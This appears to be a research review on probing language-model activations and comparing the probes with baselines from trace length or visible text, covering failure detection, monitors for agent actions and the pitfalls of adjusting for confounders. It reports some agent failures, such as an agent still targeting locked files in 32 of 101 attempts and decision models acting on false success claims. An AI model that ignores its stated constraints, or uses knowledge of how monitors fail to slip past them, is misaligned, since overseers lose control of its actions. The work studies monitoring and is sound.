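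They ran the first two probes with five random seeds and two sets of inputs: hidden states alone, and hidden states plus five statistics about the next token. Where the table has two hit rates, there is one for each set of inputs.

| Comparison | Derailed traces | Probe's hit rate | Rule's hit rate | Runs the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value and final-label probes, pooled | 818 | 31.9% to 38.0% | 44.6% | 0 of 20 |
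| Value probe, held-out problems | 205 to 242 per seed | 36.4%, 34.0% | 48.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Final-label probe, same problems | 205 to 242 per seed | 30.4%, 34.2% | 48.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, held-out problems | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |

The value probe lost the pooled comparison every time, even though it had been trained on about two thirds of those traces. On held-out problems it fell short by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the interval for each seed excluded zero. Its estimates of the solve rate had an average error of 0.123, worse than the 0.104 from always predicting zero. On the larger model, the value probe again lost in all five seeds with both sets of inputs.

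The pointer probe's result is much closer to a tie. The difference was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 1.4, and the probe's ten losses are not independent because all ten runs used the same test traces. Subhnil and colleagues also tuned the rule to maximise hits within two steps, but trained the probe to find the exact labelled step. That alone could explain a gap this small.

There is some evidence that the pointer probe detected more than length. With its five seeds averaged, the probe beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training setting and by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) under another. On about a third of the traces, only one of the two was right. Testing a predictor that combined them would show whether the traces that only the probe got right reflect useful information or mostly luck.

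Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the main obstacle. Another problem is an indexing error that placed the stored hidden-state readings up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

### Taking length out of a finished score

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a confidence probe, which predicts whether the final answer is right. Trace length could help with this prediction too, since the median incorrect trace in *U-Space* (2026) was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Harder problems explain part of this difference, but *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that length still predicted correctness after adjusting for difficulty.

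To remove such influences, Subhnil and colleagues converted the probe's probability p at the final step to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They regressed the log odds on five variables: trace length, problem difficulty, the collection the problem came from, answer length, and whether the answer was a number. They then subtracted the regression's prediction from the log odds and computed the AUROC of the remainder on held-out traces.

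Suppose the probe gives one trace a probability of 0.8 and another 0.6, which are log odds of 1.39 and 0.41. If the regression predicts log odds of 1.00 for the first and −0.20 for the second, subtracting the predictions leaves 0.39 and 0.61. The second trace now ranks higher because its log odds are further above what the regression predicts from its length and the other variables.

After adjustment, the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger. The adjusted values had standard deviations across seeds of 0.004 and 0.015, respectively. So the five variables, at least as a linear regression captures them, do not explain most of the probe's success. The adjusted AUROC still compares long traces with short ones, and the labels remain related to length, so it is not equivalent to the AUROC among traces of equal length.

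Comparing the probe with a classifier of the visible text gives more direct evidence. The classifier used eleven features of the trace's text, including the number and length of its sentences, and had an AUROC of 0.778 for the smaller model and 0.773 for the larger. Adding the probe's score raised these slightly, by 0.037 (interval 0.034 to 0.040) and 0.041 (0.037 to 0.044). The probe alone scored about 0.036 higher than the text classifier for both models, which was less than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states.

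### Why adjust the score?

Residualising the label (the probe's target) or the activations (its input) requires training a new probe. Adjusting the score keeps the existing probe and measures how much of its performance the chosen variables can account for.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, recommend regressing confounders out of a model's predictions in brain imaging, because a model can recover a confounder even after researchers have regressed it out of every input. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1 equally often at either trace length, but have the same sign in long traces and opposite signs in short ones. Each activation averages zero at both lengths, so regressing length out of each one separately changes nothing. A nonlinear probe can still recover the length by multiplying the two, since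 their product is 1 in long traces and −1 in short ones. If the probe's score is that product, regressing length out of the score leaves zero.

The confidence probe is a small transformer and could combine activations in this way. But the adjustment evaluates one trained probe, not the activations. If the probe had learned to rely almost entirely on length, its adjusted score could be near chance even though a different probe might find a signal other than length in the same hidden states.

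### A second check, on missed failures

Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong trace as missed if, at the final step, the confidence probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. The probe missed a larger share of derailed traces than of near misses, but the two kinds might also differ in length or difficulty.

They checked this in two ways. First, they fitted a regression that predicts a miss from failure type, trace length, answer position, difficulty and the starting value V*(0). For each trace, they computed the predicted chance of a miss as if it were a near miss and as if it were derailed, then averaged the differences. Second, they divided the traces into cells by starting value and by thirds of trace length, and compared miss rates within each cell that had at least 30 near misses.

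| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed traces missed | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near misses missed | 49.0% | 46.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 22.4 | 34.9 |
| Difference after regression (95% interval) | 3.7 (1.2 to 6.4) | 12.5 (10.4 to 14.3) |
| Cells where derailed traces escaped more often | 5 of 5 | 7 of 8 |

The two checks agree on the direction except in one cell, which had only 33 near misses. It is unclear whether they agree on the size, because Subhnil and colleagues report only the sign for each cell. Only the larger model's regression result exceeded the 8-point minimum they had set in advance.

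Starting value explains little of the original difference. Among traces in the same range of starting values, not matched on length, the difference for the larger model was still 34 to 39 points. The drop to 12.5 points must therefore come mainly from the other variables or from the form of the regression. The regression also included capability gaps, whose starting values are too low for any near miss to match, so its result depends more on its assumed form than the comparisons within cells do.

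Both checks compare two kinds of wrong answer, so neither confirms the adjusted AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones. The blind spot is also not a fixed property of the activations. For the larger model, the confidence probe scored a derailed trace above a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained partly on solve rates, using the same hidden states, did so only 40% of the time, though its training differed in other ways too.

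### Length while the trace is running

The length rule depends on the trace's final length L, which is unknown until the trace ends. After step 15, a trace might stop at 21 steps or continue to 41, and with f = 0.75 the rule would predict step 15 or step 30. Using L in a test of live monitoring would leak the final length, as the coding-agent checkpoints set at 25% of a run did.

The final length is not yet settled at that point, because the model samples its remaining tokens at random. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each GSM8K question. The answers were about 230 tokens long, and the length of an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that continuations from the same point in a reasoning trace also varied in length, although only slightly for Qwen3-4B.

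The failing step also depends on later text, because V* depends on the rest of the trace. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the text so far can identify the failing step exactly unless that text already determines it. All three of their localisation methods use the completed trace, so the length rule is a fair baseline for diagnosing failures afterwards. A live monitor needs a baseline built from the tokens used so far, perhaps with a forecast of the remainder such as the countdown.

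## Checking whether an action worked: the probe against the visible text

Most of the baselines so far used a few numbers from the log, such as the length of a run, so a probe can beat them by picking up anything else written there. A classifier trained on the text itself is a more demanding baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both a classifier trained on the prompt and a constant guess of the most common answer before it counts as evidence of information inside the model.

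The usual text classifier counts the words and two-word phrases in a text, gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts (a scheme known as TF-IDF), and feeds the weighted counts to a logistic regression. It can combine facts from different parts of the text only by adding up their weights, so how well it does depends on how plainly the answer appears in the text.

### Whether the last step took effect

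*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies decision models, which choose an agent's next step from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. The input contains the goal, a record of the agent's earlier actions and the current observation, such as the contents of a phone screen. If a tap fails without an error message, the record may still list it as a success. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's hidden state, at the point where it gives its answer, to predict whether the last step had taken effect.

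The experiment used recorded phone sessions from 245 apps, the simulated household ALFWorld and the online shop WebShop. It covered 1,235 points where a step should complete a task or part of one, with five versions of the same situation built for each point.

| Version | Action in the record | Success claim in the record | Effect visible in the observation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | worked |
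| 2 | yes | yes | yes | worked |
| 3 | no | no | no | did not work |
| 4 | yes | no | no | did not work |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | did not work |

For a failed step on a phone, they showed the model the screen from before the action. After a failed step in ALFWorld, the environment returned "Nothing happens.", and in WebShop the page showed the required options unselected. They tested each probe only on apps, tasks or shopping goals absent from its training data. The table gives the AUROC over all five versions for the three models they probed in every setting.

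| Setting | Model's own output | Probe | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72 to 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55 to 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In ALFWorld and WebShop, a fixed piece of text marks each failure, so the probe's perfect score is not evidence that it detects anything beyond that text. In ALFWorld, a program that searched for "Nothing happens." would score just as well.

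Separately, the probe outperformed the model's own output. When a step had failed but the record contained a claim of success, the decision models still went ahead in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting, even though their input contained evidence of the failure.

### Why phone screens are harder

On a phone, the same screen can mean success or failure depending on the goal, so no fixed phrase marks a failure. "Wi-Fi: Off" is a failure if the goal was to turn Wi-Fi on and a success if the goal was to turn it off. If both goals are equally common and half the attempts at each succeed, a classifier that adds one weight for the goal and another for the screen has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the weights. The decision model can compare the goal with the screen as it processes them, and a linear probe can detect the result of that comparison.

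The word-count classifier was also at a disadvantage on phones because it received only the screen text, while the model also received the goal and the record. The record alone is informative in these data, because it lacks the final action only in version 3, in which the step has not worked. A predictor that detects only whether the record contains the action would correctly rank two of the six pairings of a successful and a failed version and tie on the other four, for an AUROC of 0.67, which is already higher than 0.59.

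Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested the probes on versions 2 and 5 alone, where the records are the same and only the observation differs. The probes scored 0.74 to 0.79. The word-count classifier would still score 0.59, because it reads the screen, which the success claim does not change. The probes' remaining lead of 0.15 to 0.20 therefore can't come from the record, though the missing goal may explain part of it.

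Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned one of the decision models on 2,755 phone states, training extra weights equal to 0.8% of the model's size. On versions 2 and 5 from unseen apps, the fine-tuned model's output had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the probe on the original model, which was given the same text. The fine-tuned model was tested on fewer apps than the probe, but the result suggests that the probe missed some of the evidence in the text.

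### Recovering a lock from the log

A probe can also target a state variable. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave agents a file system with four files, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked file. The first message gives the lock state of every file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reverses the lock state of a random file and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked.

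The log still contains enough information to work out whether each file is locked, by taking the last value written for the file and reversing it once for each change announced since. For example, a file listed as locked and then changed three times is unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi compared this method with linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and with a word-count classifier that received the same text as the model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files, in 150 held-out episodes.

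| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replaying the log | 1.000 |
| Probe | 0.791 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.775 |
| Last value written for the file | 0.760 |

The probe's lead over the word-count classifier was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.7. Its accuracy was 92% to 96% just after a lock value appeared in the text and 55% to 70% five turns later. The accuracy of the rule that repeats the last written value fell in the same way, so the probe seems to have relied largely on that value.

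The probes and the word-count classifier had similar averages but performed differently on 122 pairs of prompts that Mouseli and Moayedi built. The prompts in each pair differed only in the opening value of one lock, which the background job had since reversed once. The word-count classifier ranked every pair the wrong way round because the word "locked" in the first message still counted towards a prediction of "locked". Probes at seven layers ranked between 11% and 51% of the pairs correctly, so the outdated value had less influence on some of them, but none did better than guessing.

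The obvious way to monitor this task is with a short program that replays the log to find which files are locked. It could check each proposed command against those locks and catch every attempt to move or delete a locked file. Even a perfect probe for the locks would not show whether the agent will respect them. When Mouseli and Moayedi placed a correct table of the locks just before the command, 32 of Qwen3-8B's 101 attempts to move or delete a file still targeted a locked one.

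### Adding hidden states to a table of game features

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests whether adding hidden states improves predictions made from the visible state of a game. The study uses bargaining games, in which two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and negotiation games, in which a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. Each offer comes with a written message, and the task is to predict whether the other agent will accept the offer.

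Shapira and colleagues trained the predictor on games between 13 language models and tested it on agents that students had built at a hackathon. The predictor also received 16 earlier games by the agent it was predicting. The game-state features were about 25 table columns, including the round, the current offer, and the offers and responses from up to five earlier rounds.

The hidden states came from Gemma-2-2B, a small separate model that read the public state of the game and the messages. It had no access to the deciding agent's activations or instructions, or to any private values. Any gain from these hidden states must therefore come from public information that the table either left out or presented in a form the predictor could not use.

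| Inputs | AUROC in bargaining | AUROC in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states alone | 0.701 | 0.536 |
| Game-state features alone | 0.756 | 0.827 |
| Both | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| Gain from adding hidden states | 0.037 | 0.011 |

In bargaining, the hidden states alone did worse than the features, but adding them to the features still helped. They would have received no credit under the rule in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to avoid this problem. The gain of 0.011 in negotiation is weak evidence because it is smaller than the standard error of either score.

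The gain remained when Shapira and colleagues added the messages to the baseline, along with a column identifying which agent had made each decision. This baseline scored 0.791 in bargaining and 0.803 in negotiation, and adding the hidden states raised the scores to 0.831 and 0.826. But the baseline had only the current round's messages, compressed to five numbers, while Gemma had the dialogue so far. The missing earlier messages could explain part of the gain. The compression was not an obvious handicap, since the five numbers had worked slightly better than a larger set in pilot runs.

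The hidden states also helped predict an agent's next offer in bargaining, reducing the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. They did not clearly improve predictions in negotiation, where the baseline already predicted offers well.

### What a lead over the text measures

Because the model computes its activations from the text, a good enough reader of the full text could match any probe on them. To see what a probe's lead then means, score each predictor by its log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let L* be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach from the full text. Then

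loss of the text classifier = L* + e_text

loss of the probe = L* + e_probe

The nonnegative terms e_text and e_probe measure how much each predictor's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The probe's lead is the text classifier's loss minus the probe's, which equals e_text − e_probe, so it is positive only when the text classifier has the larger excess loss. Pimentel and colleagues derived the general form of this result, which has an extra term for any information missing from the baseline's input. That term may be large on phones, where the word-count classifier received only the screen.

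The probe's lead over the visible text therefore measures how much easier it is to extract the answer from the activations than from the text, for the two kinds of predictor chosen. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with intercepted coded messages, which are of little use until someone decrypts them. Similarly, a language model that works out whether a phone screen matches the goal makes the answer easier for a linear probe to extract.

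The size of the lead also depends on the amount of training data and the topic. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier's AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled texts to 0.904 with all of them. Word counts alone reached 0.90 to 0.98 in detecting toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because such texts contain distinctive words. But in judging sentiment, a method based on activations led by 13 percentage points.

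Some papers infer too much from a probe's small lead over a text classifier. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for flattering or overly agreeable answers with a word-count classifier of the same answers. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.03 for one model and by 0.03 to 0.08 for another. This shows only that the word-count classifier did not recover some structure in the activations. The paper goes further and infers that this structure cannot be recovered from the text.

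The two predictors also need access to the same text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes were only modestly better than a word-count classifier before the model had reasoned about its decision, and much better afterwards. But the classifier was trained only on the input, while the later activations also reflected the model's written reasoning. The result supports the paper's conclusion that the reasoning adds information beyond what the prompt provides, but a classifier that was also given the reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

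### What this is worth to a monitor

Ease of extraction matters because a monitor has limited time and few labelled examples. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used their probe to block a decision to stop, move on or buy when the last step seemed to have failed. This added 0.04% to 2.0% to the time per decision, while separately asking the same model whether the step had worked added 93% to 98%. On phones, a probe trained on ten labelled episodes was better than the model's own output.

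A stronger text reader can be just as accurate as the probe but require more model calls. In a text simulation of phone tasks, the agent completed 77.2% of tasks without a monitor, 82.4% with the probe, and 81.5% when a separate 9-billion-parameter language model checked each decision to stop. Checking with the language model took 6.18 model calls per completed task, compared with 4.86 with the probe.

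High accuracy on prepared examples did not carry over to live agents. In WebShop, the probe trained on the five-version data blocked 95% of purchases, and the share of successful tasks fell from 8.5% to 2.5%. After Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues retrained it on 480 states from the agent itself, the share rose to 13.5%.

A rise in completed tasks does not prove that the monitor blocks the right decisions. In ALFWorld, the retrained probe raised success from 42.5% to 61.2%, but blocking decisions at random at a similar rate raised it to 58.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of actions fail, so most of the checked steps had failed and trying again was nearly always right.

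When a monitor already reads the text, the probe should be judged by whether its scores improve the monitor's performance. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that measured this by running the same monitor with and without the probe's scores. The improvement was small, and the scores made performance worse on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to determine the answer.

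A builder may also not need the activations from the original run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) proposes testing this by training one monitor on the original activations and others on activations from replays, such as one with the whole conversation pasted into a single message. If a monitor trained on replays does as well, the advantage comes from having a language model process the text, not from the original run itself. The bargaining study already worked without the agent's own activations, so a similar monitor could use a small open model to read the logs of an agent whose activations are unavailable.

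## Why adjusting for the state can erase a real signal or create a false one

Matching, stratifying and regression all hold the visible state constant, but after the first step the agent has helped to produce that state. A gambler's balance in round five is a confounder that affects the chance of going bankrupt. It also depends on the gambler's earlier bets, so it partly reflects a tendency to bet high, which may be what the researcher hopes to find in the activations. Any control for the balance in a slot-machine game can therefore remove some of that signal. The first-step restriction avoids this problem only because the agent has not yet made any choices.

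### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists met this problem in studies of long treatments. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) discusses patients with HIV who may take the drug zidovudine. A low count of CD4 immune cells makes a doctor more likely to prescribe the drug and also predicts a worse outcome, so the count is a confounder. But earlier treatment also changes the count. The teaching chapter *Time-varying confounding* points out that leaving the count out of the analysis confounds the result, while adjusting for it blocks the part of the drug's effect that runs through the count.

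The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, calls this loop treatment-confounder feedback. It gives an example with 32,000 imaginary patients, in which the drug has no effect on anyone's health score. A random half of the patients get the drug in the first month. In the second month, 40% of those with a high count and 80% of those with a low count get it. The table leaves out patients who got the drug in only one of the months.

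| Treatment | CD4 count in second month | Patients | Average health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither month | high | 2,400 | 84 |
| Neither month | low | 2,400 | 52 |
| Both months | high | 3,200 | 76 |
| Both months | low | 6,400 | 44 |

Without adjustment, the treated patients average 54.7 and the untreated 68.0, so the drug appears to lower the average by 13.3 points. Comparing patients with the same count shows a loss of 8 points in both count groups, so no weighted average of the two can give the true effect of zero.

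Adjusting for the count fails because the drug raises it. A treated patient whose count is still low probably has a severely weakened immune system, while an untreated patient with the same count may be less ill. Matching on the count therefore compares sicker treated patients with healthier untreated ones.

Robins published a solution in 1986, the g-formula. It averages the outcomes over the counts that each course of treatment would itself produce:

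Σ E[Y | a₀, a₁, L = l] × P(L = l | a₀)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the treatments in the two months, L is the count, and the sum is over the values of L. Half of the patients treated in the first month have a high count, compared with a quarter of the untreated. The averages are 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60 with treatment and 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60 without, so the difference is zero.

Whether this argument applies to a probe depends on the question, since a hidden state is not a treatment. An operator who already sees the balance may only want to know whether the probe improves the forecast. Comparing forecasts with and without the activations at a given balance answers that correctly. The same comparison can mislead a researcher who uses it to decide whether the activations encode a tendency of the agent, or whether that tendency leads to failure.

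### A real signal erased

Suppose every player starts with $100. Half are bold and stake $50 a round, and half are cautious and stake $10. A player wins 30% of the time, and a win pays three times the stake.

| Player | After losing the first round | After winning it |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | $50 | $200 |
| Cautious | $90 | $120 |

A bold player who loses the first round stakes the last $50 in the second. By the end of that round, 49% of the bold players and none of the cautious ones are bankrupt. A probe that detected boldness after the first round would therefore predict these bankruptcies with an AUROC of 0.83.

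The researcher now tries to control for the balance by comparing bold and cautious players who have the same balance. No such players exist, however many games the researcher records. In causal inference this is a failure of overlap, or positivity. *Optimal Balancing of Time-Dependent Confounders for Marginal Structural Models* (2018) defines positivity as the condition that the probability of treatment, given the history, is never 0 or 1. Here a player with $90 has probability 0 of being bold.

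Flexible residualisation removes the signal completely. Boldness is constant at each balance, so a predictor that can give a separate answer for each balance identifies every bold player, and subtracting its prediction removes boldness from the activations. If the researcher residualises the label instead, the residuals average zero at each balance, so boldness cannot predict them.

A state-only baseline that flags players with $50 has an AUROC of 0.93, well above the boldness probe's. The researcher would conclude that the probe adds nothing beyond the balance, which is correct for forecasting. But the baseline does well because the balance indicates which players are bold. Having $50 is dangerous only because a bold player holds it. A cautious player with $50 would stake $10 and could not go bankrupt in the next round.

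Linear residualisation has the opposite result. Bold players hold $95 on average and cautious ones $99, while the standard deviation of all balances is about $50. The correlation between boldness and balance is only −0.04, so a linear fit removes less than 0.2% of the variation in boldness. The signal survives, along with most of the confound. A probe that measures how far the balance is from $105 would separate the bold players, at $50 and $200, from the cautious ones, at $90 and $120, just as a probe that reads boldness would. The two probes classify every player the same way, so no analysis of these data can distinguish them.

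Waiting until after the third round helps a little, because some players of both kinds can then be matched. A player who wins one of three rounds breaks even at any stake, so 29% of the bold players and 44% of the cautious ones hold exactly $100 at that point. But this matching covers only players who broke even, and by then 49% of the bold players have gone bankrupt.

Even with good overlap, adjusting for the state can mislead if part of the effect passes through it. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. It often shrinks the estimate, and if the whole effect passes through the adjusted variable, the estimate becomes zero. But *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that over-adjustment can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. In the paper's simulation, higher education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting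 for smoking raises the estimate to 13 points, because education reduces smoking and the adjustment removes that benefit.

The same could happen with a coding agent's habit of checking its work. Checking catches mistakes but uses tokens, which raises the risk of running out of budget. Holding token use constant removes that risk from the comparison but keeps the benefit, so a probe that detects the habit would seem to predict success better than the habit really does.

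### A false signal at equal balances

Holding the state constant can also create an association. Suppose bold players stake $20 in each of three rounds and cautious players stake $10, with the same odds as before.

| Wins | Chance | Bold player's balance | Cautious player's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | $40 | $70 |
| 1 | 44.1% | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 18.9% | $160 | $130 |
| 3 | 2.7% | $220 | $160 |

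The number of wins depends only on luck and has the same distribution in both groups, so on its own it doesn't predict who is bold. Among players with $160, however, every bold player has won twice and every cautious player three times, so the win count separates them perfectly. With 1,000 players of each kind, 189 bold and 27 cautious players hold $160.

A variable with two causes is a collider, and the association that appears between those causes when a researcher holds it constant is **collider bias**. For example, a player's balance depends on both the stake and luck. If two players have the same profit, the one with the smaller stakes must have been luckier.

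Residualisation produces the same bias. Over all 2,000 players, the correlation between wins and boldness is zero. If the researcher subtracts from each variable its average at each balance, the correlation between the residuals is −0.31. If the researcher instead subtracts a straight-line prediction based on the balance, the correlation is +0.12. The adjustment creates both correlations, and they have opposite signs.

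Now suppose that a layer's activations encode the number of wins but nothing about the stakes. A probe trained on players with $160 would identify the bold ones without error, and the researcher might conclude that the network represents a taste for risk, even though the probe relies only on the number of wins. Tested on all players, without matching, the probe would have an AUROC of 0.5. A signal that appears only after adjustment therefore needs an explanation, although the breast cancer example shows that adjustment can also reveal a real effect.

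Similar cases could arise outside gambling. If a researcher matches coding runs from different tasks on the number of tokens used, the runs on hard tasks will tend to be terser, because hard tasks and wordy writing both use more tokens. A probe that detects terse writing would then seem to predict failure.

### When the state overlaps with the target

The damage from adjustment depends on how strongly the state is related to what the researcher wants to measure. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, simulated this for automatic scores of text quality, which may respond to surface features such as length. Each simulated score was the sum of the true quality, 1.2 times an irrelevant surface feature (the artefact), and noise. They predicted the score from the artefact, subtracted the prediction, and measured the score's AUROC for identifying high quality.

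| Correlation between quality and artefact | AUROC before adjustment | AUROC after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.737 |

The adjustment removed the artefact in both cases, in the sense that the adjusted score predicted it no better than chance. The difference lies in what else it removed. If quality and artefact each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the regression gives the artefact a coefficient of 1.2 + ρ. Subtracting the prediction leaves

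quality − ρ × artefact + noise

The part that comes from quality now has a variance of 1 − ρ², which is 0.36 at a correlation of 0.8, while the noise is as large as before. Both adjustments would pass a check that only tests whether the state is gone from the residual.

The harmful cases are also hard to recognise in advance. Weon and Kang tested three language models as judges of real computer code, choosing samples so that correct code had more comments than faulty code. The judges preferred correct code about as often regardless of how strong this link was. When the link was perfect, adjusting for format reduced the share of pairs that the judges ranked correctly by 0.27 to 0.33. Meanwhile, the share of score variance that format could account for rose from zero to as much as 0.71, although the judges had shown no overall dependence on format. Similarly, a probe may not be reading the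 balance even if the balance predicts its score well.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) shows how a probe's score, a rank correlation, shrinks as a researcher adds controls. The probe reads activations from GPT-2, a small language model, and predicts the model's loss on each token, which measures how badly the model predicted that token.

| Controls | Correlation between probe and loss |
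|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| Probability of the model's favourite next token | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the overall size of the activations | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the spread of the next-token probabilities | 0.211 |

Across 14 models, controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the activations removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. Carmichael describes what raw probes find as largely output confidence. For a monitor that already has access to the confidence, the reduced correlation is the right figure. But the model computes its confidence from the activations that the probe reads, so the confidence may result from the information the probe has found. The drop therefore shows how much the two predictors overlap, but not that the probe merely copies the confidence. The final figure also depends on how many controls the researcher adds. A third control removed about a quarter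 of the remaining correlation, and a fourth might remove more.

### State variables that are missing or imprecise

Adjustment can also remove too little of the state's effect. An agent's log usually gives the exact balance, but researchers often group balances into bands to get enough matches. Suppose a low-balance band contains 250 decision points at $5, of which 200 end in bankruptcy, and 250 at $40, of which 100 do. A probe that reads only the exact balance would have an AUROC of 0.71 within this band, so it would pass the matched control despite detecting nothing beyond the balance.

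Adjusting for a summary of the agent's past choices raises a similar problem. *Causal Inference* explains that even random errors in the record of past treatment can create an association where there is no effect, because past treatment confounds the effect of later treatment. An agent's average stake is an imperfect record of this kind if the order of the bets also matters.

Some confounders never appear in the log. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) tested the deliberately implausible idea that drinking alcohol directly leads people to sniff substances such as glue and spray paint. In a US survey with 56,705 respondents, drinking predicted the use of all 11 substances after adjustment for age, income, education and other background facts. Also adjusting for cannabis, hallucinogen and cigarette use weakened the associations,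 but three remained statistically significant with more than 20 controls. Press suspects that unmeasured traits such as thrill-seeking explain the remaining associations.

Press also simulated respondents whose answers all depend on one hidden trait and have no effect on each other. If any two answers have a correlation of r and the regression includes k − 1 controls, the false effect of one answer on another is roughly

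3r / k

in log odds. With r = 0.1, it is 0.15 with one control and still 0.03 with eight. Task difficulty could play the part of the hidden trait in agent data, since prompt length, error counts and tokens used are all imperfect signs of it. A probe that reads difficulty more accurately than these variables would keep some of its advantage after adjustment for all of them.

Residualisation can add information about the confounder to the data. Suppose an activation is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 at low balances and 0.51 at high ones. Subtracting each group's average leaves values of −0.50 and 0.50 at low balances and −0.51 and 0.49 at high ones. The original activation carried almost no information about the balance, but a flexible probe can now identify the balance group from the second decimal place.

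Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) call this kind of problem *confound-leakage*. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely case, in which removing sex, age and education made predictions slightly better when it should have made them worse. The paper attributes the improvement to leakage, which it describes as expected when the confounders are strongly related to the target and the model has many inputs. Outcome probes often meet both conditions. Weon and Kang found a related effect on a set of sentence pairs. After linear adjustment, a nonlinear classifier's success at recovering the prediction made from surface features rose from 0.581 to 0.827.

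Matching by discarding cases can introduce its own bias. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Discarding people until brain sizes matched made the scores too high, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Regressing brain size out of the whole data set made the scores too low, sometimes significantly below chance. Fitting the regression separately within each cross-validation fold removed this downward bias. Discarding runs until the balances match could inflate a probe's scores in the same way.

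### Setting the state at random

A researcher who controls the environment can break the link between the agent's choices and its state. In the first gambling example, the casino could announce after round one that it is resetting each player's balance at random to $50, $90, $120 or $200. The balance would then be unrelated to the player's boldness or luck, and there would be players of both kinds at each balance.

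This design measures how the balance itself affects the probe's score and the outcome, and tests whether the probe can still distinguish players with equal balances. It recovers the signal that the earlier adjustment erased. Among players reset to $50, 70% of the bold ones go bankrupt in the next round and none of the cautious ones do, so a boldness probe has an AUROC of 0.88 within that group.

The reset has to come at the step where the researcher applies the probe. Suppose instead that players start with either $100 or $140, at random. After a loss in the first round, a player with $90 is either a bold player who started with $140 or a cautious player who started with $100. If the researcher then matches players on this later balance, the starting amount reveals who is bold, which is collider bias again.

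The design assumes that the agent treats money from a reset like money it has won. Secretly changing the number in the log would be simpler, but it would make the history contradict itself, and the model might respond to that. The log still shows the earlier bets, so a successful probe may be reading the agent's boldness from the visible text.

Researchers have tested probes by deliberately changing the state, though mostly without random assignment. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses pairs of prompts describing two places on a path that the model did not choose. In one prompt, the first place leads towards a reward and the second to a dead end; the other prompt swaps them. The labels and the chosen action stay the same, so a probe can be right about both prompts only by responding to the difference. In exploratory results, probes could decode information about the map, but the paper reports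 no evidence for the more specific contribution it tested for. Mouseli and Moayedi's pairs of lock prompts and the five versions of each phone step in *Claim Laundering* follow the same principle. In all of these, the label comes from the constructed situation, not from whether an agent later fails.

Researchers can also test an adjustment by changing the input deliberately. Weon and Kang added or removed comments in computer programs without changing what the programs did, and ran tests to see which programs were correct. Residualisation reduced the effect of the comments on a reward model's scores by about 0.12, and changed the score gap between correct and faulty programs by less than 0.01. Weon and Kang could therefore confirm that the adjustment had removed the effect of format and preserved the effect of quality. The adjustment worked less well for other styles of edit, and made one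 format effect larger.

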